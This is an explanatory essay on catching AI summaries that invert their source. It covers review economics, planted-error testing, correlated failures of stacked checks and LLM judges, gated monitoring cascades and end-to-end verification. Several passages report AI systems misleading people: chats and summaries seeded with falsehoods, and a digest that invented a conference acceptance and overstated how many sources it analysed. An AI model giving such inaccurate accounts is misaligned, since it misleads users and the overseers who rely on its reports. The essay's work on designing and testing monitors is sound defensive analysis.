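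People may remember a report's conclusion better than a road sign they saw once, so the effect may not be the same size for documents. But similar effects occur with text. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and were tested on the effect of an AI-generated report a day later. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that errors in the AI's text distorted people's memory and perception of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report gave partial protection.

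Other researchers had an AI slip small falsehoods into conversations about articles that people had read. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* that this gave participants more false memories and fewer correct ones. Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes similar losses after misleading AI summaries or chats, and adds that people became less confident in their correct memories.

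### Improving review

The most direct improvement is to have reviewers consult the source again. Whether this is worth the time depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. If a check takes time $t$ and catches a share $D$ of errors, a share $\pi$ of summaries contain one, and each error that gets through costs time $L$, then checking every summary pays when

$$\pi D L > t$$

In *Counting the Bandages*, a full check took 27 minutes and caught every error, and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking every draft was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of them were wrong. If 1% of summaries are inverted, and a six-minute check catches 72% of these (the experts' overall detection rate in StorySumm), checking is worthwhile only if a missed inversion does more harm than losing about 14 hours of work. An inverted summary of a routine meeting would rarely do that much harm,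 but one used in a decision about a drug could easily do far more.

Linking each claim to the relevant passage, or showing the two texts side by side, could make checking faster. A link could also remove the need to guess where to look. When the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* had only one lookup, it chose the line with the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. But a link that highlights only part of a sentence could hide a "not", just as a partial quotation can. StorySumm did not compare displays, so it can't show how many more errors either aid would help people find.

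Better reviewers help a great deal. Before choosing their annotators, Subbiah and colleagues asked four people from each of two freelance platforms to judge the summaries. The Amazon Mechanical Turk group rated 97% of the summaries faithful, and the Upwork group rated 64% faithful. The researchers themselves rated 45% faithful, and the final figure was 37.5%.

The researchers were experts in judging faithfulness but not in the subject of the stories. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), writers judged summaries of their own stories, and each of the three models made errors in more than half of its summaries. Few reviewers could know a source better than its writer, but the study doesn't show how many of these errors an outsider would have missed. Expertise can also be a disadvantage when a finding is surprising, for the same reason a monitor's knowledge of the world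 can be.

Sampling saves time, but it is better for measuring errors than for stopping them. Suppose a company produces 10,000 summaries, 100 of which are inverted, and a reviewer checks a random 300. The sample will contain about three of the inversions, so about 97 will reach readers unchecked. The sample has a 5% chance of containing no inversions. If the reviewer catches only 60% of the inversions they see, the chance of finding none rises to 16%, and the company may wrongly conclude that it has no problem.

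Planted errors can show how much a reviewer misses. The company mixes some deliberately inverted summaries, and some known to be faithful, into the ones awaiting review. If the reviewer flags a share $D$ of the planted inversions, $F$ of the faithful summaries and $r$ of the ordinary ones, the estimated share of ordinary summaries that are inverted is

$$\pi = \frac{r-F}{D-F}$$

For example, if the reviewer flags 60% of the planted inversions, 1% of the faithful summaries and 3% of the ordinary ones, then an estimated 3.4% of the ordinary summaries contain inversions. This assumes that inversions are the only errors the reviewer flags and that the planted ones are as hard to spot as real ones. The second assumption may be wrong, since perplexity detected planted errors much better than natural ones.

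Detection also depends on the kind of error. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* found 67% of the mistakes that researchers planted in formulas but only 56% of those in ordinary text. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers would notice a missing "not" should therefore test them on faithful summaries by its own model, with the "not" deleted from some. It also has to keep the altered summaries from reaching readers.

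## How should layers of checks be arranged against this failure?

Catching inverted summaries requires at least one check that compares the output with its source, and this check has to run even when the other checks find no problem. Checks on format and wording are worth keeping for other faults, but adding more of them doesn't reduce the number of inversions that reach readers. A developer who assumes that every extra layer helps can underestimate the risk of inversions many times over.

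### Why multiplying miss rates misleads

Few safeguards are perfect, so engineers often use several in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains this approach, known as *defense in depth*, with the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. If layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of bad outputs and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all $k$ of them is

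$$P(\text{all miss}) = m_1 \times m_2 \times \cdots \times m_k$$

Two layers that each miss 10% would then let through only 1%.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 bad outputs, of which 900 are malformed and 100 are inverted. Two surface layers each catch all the malformed outputs and none of the inverted ones, so each misses 10% of the total. A source-comparing checker catches 70% of each kind. Multiplying the miss rates gives an estimate of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 bad outputs reaching readers.

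| | Malformed outputs missed | Inverted outputs missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from multiplying | | | 3 |
| Checker runs on every output | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Checker runs only after a surface alarm | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The true number is 30, because the surface layers do nothing about the inversions and the checker misses 30% of them. If the checker runs only after a surface alarm, it never receives an inverted output, and all 100 get through. (This assumes that the system blocks everything the surface layers flag. If the checker could overrule them, it would also release 270 of the malformed outputs.)

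The prediction fails because each surface layer's 10% miss rate is an average of 0% for malformed outputs and 100% for inverted ones. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ vary with the kind of error, and the layers fail independently within each kind, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \overline{m_1}\,\overline{m_2} + \mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)$$

where the bars denote averages over all bad outputs. For the two surface layers, this is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, so together they miss as much as either does alone. Inversions are a *shared blind spot*, a class of errors that several layers miss together. A third surface layer of the same kind would cut the prediction from 3 to 0.3 but leave the true number at 30.

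If a developer knows only the average miss rates, the safest assumption is that the whole stack performs no better than its best layer:

$$P(\text{all miss}) \le \min_i m_i$$

In the example, that allows for up to 100 misses.

### Do real checks fail independently?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested the multiplication rule on checks that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

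| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted to get past both | Actually got past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together missed almost five times as many actions as predicted. The rules and the judge together missed close to the number predicted, perhaps because the rules look for fixed patterns in the text while the judge interprets it. But only seven actions got past both, too few for Yang to conclude that their failures are independent.

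Independence also helps little if one of the layers can't detect the fault. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from a field they didn't cover. A text rule would miss nearly every inverted summary, so it would add almost nothing. Its failures would still be almost independent of the checker's, since a layer that always fails can't fail more often on the cases the checker finds hard.

Developers often try to get independent judgments by using models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither, which is much the same decision that a source-comparing checker makes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they are worth about

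$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On another dataset, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would have been expected. Agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, and unanimous answers were wrong about 9% of the time.

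Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the sample deliberately included many pairs on which they disagreed. About half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs were contradictions reported where the annotators saw none, which in a monitor would be false alarms rather than missed inversions. But differences in difficulty, measured by annotator disagreement, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall.

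Programs written by AI have a similar problem. In a classic experiment, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a new version of the experiment that used 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) concludes that layers that fail for the same reasons "give little more than one". It lists as an open question whether the layers around AI agents are independent enough for defense in depth to work.

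### The case for and against gated cascades

In a *gated cascade*, an expensive check runs only on outputs that a cheap check has already flagged. This saves money and time, and it reduces false alarms because the system blocks an output only if both checks flag it.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to build a simple gate. Their monitor scores a model's output at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The system can then stop the model, call a stronger checker or ask a person. To set the threshold, the developer runs the monitor on $n$ good outputs and picks the highest threshold at which the number of false alarms, $a$, satisfies

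$$\frac{a+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For example, with 199 good outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce at most nine false alarms. The limit then holds on average for new outputs of the same kind.

This procedure controls false alarms, but the detection rate depends on the score. On mathematical problems, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a separate model that scored each step of the solution caught over 90% of wrong solutions. The writing model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to use, caught about half. A cascade that sends only the solutions flagged by those probabilities to the next checker could therefore catch at most about half of the wrong solutions, however good that checker was.

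In general, if the gate flags a share $D_g$ of inversions and the checker catches a share $D_c$ of the ones it receives, the cascade catches

$$D = D_g \times D_c$$

The earlier example had 10,000 summaries, 100 of them inverted, and a checker with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Suppose a surface gate flags 5% of summaries, whether or not they are inverted. The table shows average numbers for four arrangements.

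| Arrangement | Summaries the checker reads | Inversions caught, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker reads everything | 10,000 | 90 | 495 |
| Checker reads only what the gate flags | 500 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Checker also reads a random 10% of the rest | 1,450 | 13 | 72 |
| Checker reads everything, and a second checker reads what it flags | 10,000 | 81 | 99 |

The surface gate cuts false alarms from 495 to 25, but it cuts correct alarms in the same proportion, so only about 15% of alarms are correct with or without the gate. The gate is no better at catching inversions than picking 500 summaries at random.

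The last row is also a gated cascade, but its gate reads the source. If the second checker confirms 90% of the correct alarms and rejects 80% of the false ones, about 45% of the remaining alarms are right, but it also rejects correct alarms for nine inversions. The gain would be smaller if the two checkers tended to make the same mistakes, as the models in Kohli's panel did.

Calibrating the surface gate to catch more inversions would not solve the problem. Schirmer and colleagues' method can also limit the share of bad outputs a monitor misses, but if the gate's score is unrelated to whether a summary is inverted, the gate would have to flag 90% of all summaries to catch 90% of the inverted ones. The checker would then have to read nearly all the summaries.

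Statistical guarantees for cascades don't necessarily help either. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, the guarantees for a common type of cascade in data processing limit how far its results differ from those of the more expensive model, but not how far they differ from the truth.

Gating saves little money when the documents are short. At GPT-6 Sol's cost per output in the RAGTruth test, checking 10,000 summaries would cost about $41. People's time can cost much more. At six minutes per alarm, reviewing the 585 alarms in the first row would take about 58 hours, and reviewing the 180 in the last row would take 18. A gate may therefore be most useful for deciding which alarms a person reviews.

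Running an expensive checker only when a cheap signal looks bad makes more sense for long documents, or for live conversations where a two-second delay matters. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of Schirmer and colleagues' work, describes this kind of tiered monitoring. Their results don't contradict the argument against using surface features to decide what gets checked, since their best signal for mathematics came from a model that could judge the reasoning. A company that can't afford to check every summary could also choose by importance, for example by checking all summaries used in medical decisions, whether or not they raised an alarm.

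### An observer that waits for an alarm

Two studies of a working system show how a surface gate can limit a more capable check. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) examined 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing daily digests. The automatic checks reported no problem during any of these failures. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, but a person reading the output found about 70% of the failures.

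The sample leaves out failures that the tests caught in time, so that figure doesn't mean the tests were useless. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu then looked at 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place at the time could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterward would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 if they had happened again.

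*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to automate some of this human reading. Five fixed rules check for signs of earlier failures, such as error codes in a digest or the same filler sentence repeated three times. A language-model judge runs only if a rule fires, and it must support its verdict with exact quotations from the output.

In tests, the rules caught all six examples of known failures and flagged none of four good outputs. They missed all four new kinds of failure, such as an invented conference acceptance. Wu tested only the rules, so the result doesn't show how well the judge would have done on the new cases, but in normal operation the judge would never have received them.

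The scope was also limited. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left nothing in the output for a content reader to find, for example because a job had never run. The observer could have detected five others partly and only three fully.

The observer then ran for 12 recorded days, able to affect quality scores and alert a person. It raised no alarms, so its precision was undefined and the judge cost nothing. Wu had committed in advance to reporting such a result as a lack of evidence rather than a success. The next 56 daily records also contained no alarms, but during that period the operator noticed that a digest had invented a category of source reliability and overrated a social media post. None of the five rules could detect either fault. Wu added a sixth rule the same day.

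Both studies describe one system with one human operator, who built it, classified its failures and wrote the papers with help from an AI model. The 70% figure may partly reflect how closely this operator read the output. None of the observer's test cases is described as an inverted summary. But the limitation doesn't depend on these numbers, because a judge that runs only after an alarm can't catch a failure that doesn't trigger one.

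### Errors that pass from stage to stage

A summary is often the input to another step. One model might summarize a trial report, a second might write a recommendation based on the summary, and a third might check the recommendation against the summary. If the summary wrongly says that the drug reduced deaths, a recommendation to use the drug will pass the check because it matches the summary. Each rewrite is also another chance to invert the claim.

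In Wu's earlier study, a technical fault led to a false analysis. A corrupted character in text from the web cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an error message. A logging function wrote the message to the channel from which the program collected the model's findings, so the program stored the error as a finding. At the next stage, a model looking for themes in the stored findings wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system sent this to the user as a normal digest.

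A simple rule could have caught the error message at the first stage, when its form was still obviously wrong, but by the last stage it had become fluent text. Even a checker that compared the analysis with its source might have passed it if that source had been the stored findings, which were full of platform errors. The main fix was to send error messages to a separate channel.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how a three-stage system responds when its evidence gets worse. The study used 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer finance agency, each in four versions: one clean, one compressed so that details could be lost, one with parts missing, and one with conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 made a decision about each version, audited it, and then handled an escalation stage meant to recover from any problem. Of the 720 planned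 calls to the model, 713 produced usable records.

The table shows how often the output had the required format.

| Evidence | Decision | Audit | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% |
| Compressed | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% |

Valid output was more common with every kind of degraded evidence than with clean evidence, although the increases for missing parts were small and could be due to chance. An operator who watched only the format would have thought the system was improving. Rahman doesn't know why this happened. One possibility is that the model had less information to fit into the required format. The rate of valid output with clean evidence was also low, which left plenty of room for it to rise.

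Detecting a fault is not enough if the next stage cannot correct it. In the study, all 141 valid audits of degraded evidence reported a problem, but none of the 112 valid escalations recovered from it. Six of the audits also gave false assurance, according to the study's coding.

The study's main weakness is that it measured success from the model's own output. A stage counted as successful if its output was valid and the model gave a positive judgment of validity. No person or independent program checked these judgments. A model that correctly reported inadequate evidence could therefore count as a failure, so the zero success rate for degraded evidence may reflect the scoring as much as the decisions. The format results don't have this problem. The study covered one model and one run, and it didn't test whether fetching more evidence or asking a person would have helped.

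### The end-to-end argument

Computer scientists faced a similar question when designing networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark consider how to copy a file from one computer to another without damage. The network can attach a checksum, a number computed from the data, to each packet and test it on arrival. But a faulty disk, a programming error or a memory error in either computer can also damage the file, and the packet checksums don't detect this damage.

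Their solution is to store a checksum with the original file. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads its copy back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to the first computer for comparison. If the two checksums differ, the transfer starts again. The check covers every step in between, including ones the designer didn't think of. Their general principle, the *end-to-end argument*, is that some functions can be performed completely only with knowledge that the application at the ends of the system has.

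"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at M.I.T. that tested a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts. One gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data in its memory. The checksums protected data only while it traveled between gateways, so they didn't reveal the swaps. Programmers had assumed the network was reliable, and some of an operating system's source files were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them with old printed listings by hand.

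A summary that inverts its source can pass a series of format checks. The model introduces the error when it writes the sentence, and every later check confirms only that the sentence is well formed. The decisive check therefore has to compare the original document with the text that a reader or another program will act on.

Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for lower-level checks. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages has only a 37% chance of arriving complete, so repairing losses along the way avoids many repeated transfers. Similarly, a schema validator can reject a broken record early, which saves the system a comparison with the source. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and warn that designers must identify the ends carefully. In the Hugging Face case, the right end was the original set of notes, not the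 stored findings that the last model received.

A correctly transferred file is identical to the original, so a checksum can detect almost any change. But even a good summary differs from its source, so the checker has to judge whether the difference matters. A well-placed check therefore makes it possible to detect an inversion but doesn't guarantee it.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a safety property of an AI agent can be checked only once the necessary information is available. For example, software can check a care robot's plan against its instructions before the robot moves, but it needs current information about the building to check whether a room is accessible.

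Their layers each protect a different property, and all of them have to hold. If three layers hold with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then, without any assumption of independence,

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

If a system is safe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds with 95% probability, the system is safe at least 85% of the time. A format check and a faithfulness check combine in a similar way, because a summary has to be both well-formed and faithful. Treating them as backups for each other leads to the mistaken prediction of 3 misses in the earlier example.

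### Choosing and testing the layers

The system must first keep the source. A system that stores only summaries can't check them later, and one that replaces an old document with an updated version may check a summary against the wrong text. The system should also record what the model received. In Wu's system, a digest included the claim that 19 sources had been analyzed, although four had never reached the model. Keeping and sharing sources has drawbacks, especially if they contain private medical or business information and the checker belongs to another company.

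Later stages should be able to reread the source too. A model that writes a recommendation could receive the relevant passage of the trial report along with the summary. It might then detect a contradiction between them, although it might also just rely on the summary. Rereading uses more tokens at every stage, and none of these studies measured how many inversions it would prevent. If a program can compute a value, it should send that value directly to later stages as well as to the reader.

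If the checker can't read every output, it should read a random sample of the unflagged ones. Otherwise, a company would learn only about the errors its gate can already detect. In the earlier table, a 10% sample raised the number of inversions caught only from 4.5 to 13, so it is mainly useful for testing the gate. If inversions are as common among unflagged summaries as among flagged ones, the gate is no better than chance at finding them.

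A second source-comparing checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of inversions and the system flags a summary if either objects. If their errors were independent, 9 of 100 inversions would get through. If their errors overlapped as much as those of Yang's two judges, about 21 would. The second figure is only a rough guide, since Yang tested judgments about actions, not summaries. False alarms would also rise. Two checkers that each flag 5% of faithful summaries would together flag between 5% and 10%.

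Adding a check that uses a different method may help more than adding one that uses a different company's model. For example, a coverage check run alongside a claim-by-claim check might detect that the true finding is missing, even if the claim-by-claim check accepted the false one. None of these studies tested how often the two methods miss the same inversions.

Developers therefore need to test the whole stack with planted inversions, like those suggested earlier for testing human reviewers. In the example with 1,000 bad outputs, a test that used only malformed outputs would have given each surface layer a perfect score. The results should show which planted errors each layer missed, not just how many, because the overlap between those misses determines what another layer would add. Yang found that an extended set of rules missed 20% fewer actions than the original set when used alone,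 but caught nothing that the original rules and three judges had together let through.

The number of planted errors also matters. If a stack of checks catches all 100, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, or higher if natural inversions are harder to detect than planted ones.

Planted errors can also reveal a check that isn't working at all. For months, 67 checks in Wu's system ran no code but always reported success. Wu found them after planting a fault that a new check failed to report. In the later study, Wu switched off each rule in turn to confirm that the failure it was supposed to catch would then get through. A related precaution is to give a checker a separate result for "could not read the source", so that a missing document doesn't count as a pass.

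Every extra layer adds maintenance and new ways to fail. Wu's observer itself failed silently ten times during the study. In one case, it read only the beginning of a document and reported that the document had been cut off. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that several safeguards are better than one, while Wu recommends trying to retire an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. The two positions are compatible if there is evidence that each layer catches something the others miss. In the example with 1,000 bad outputs, the company could remove either surface layer and the number missed would stay at 30.
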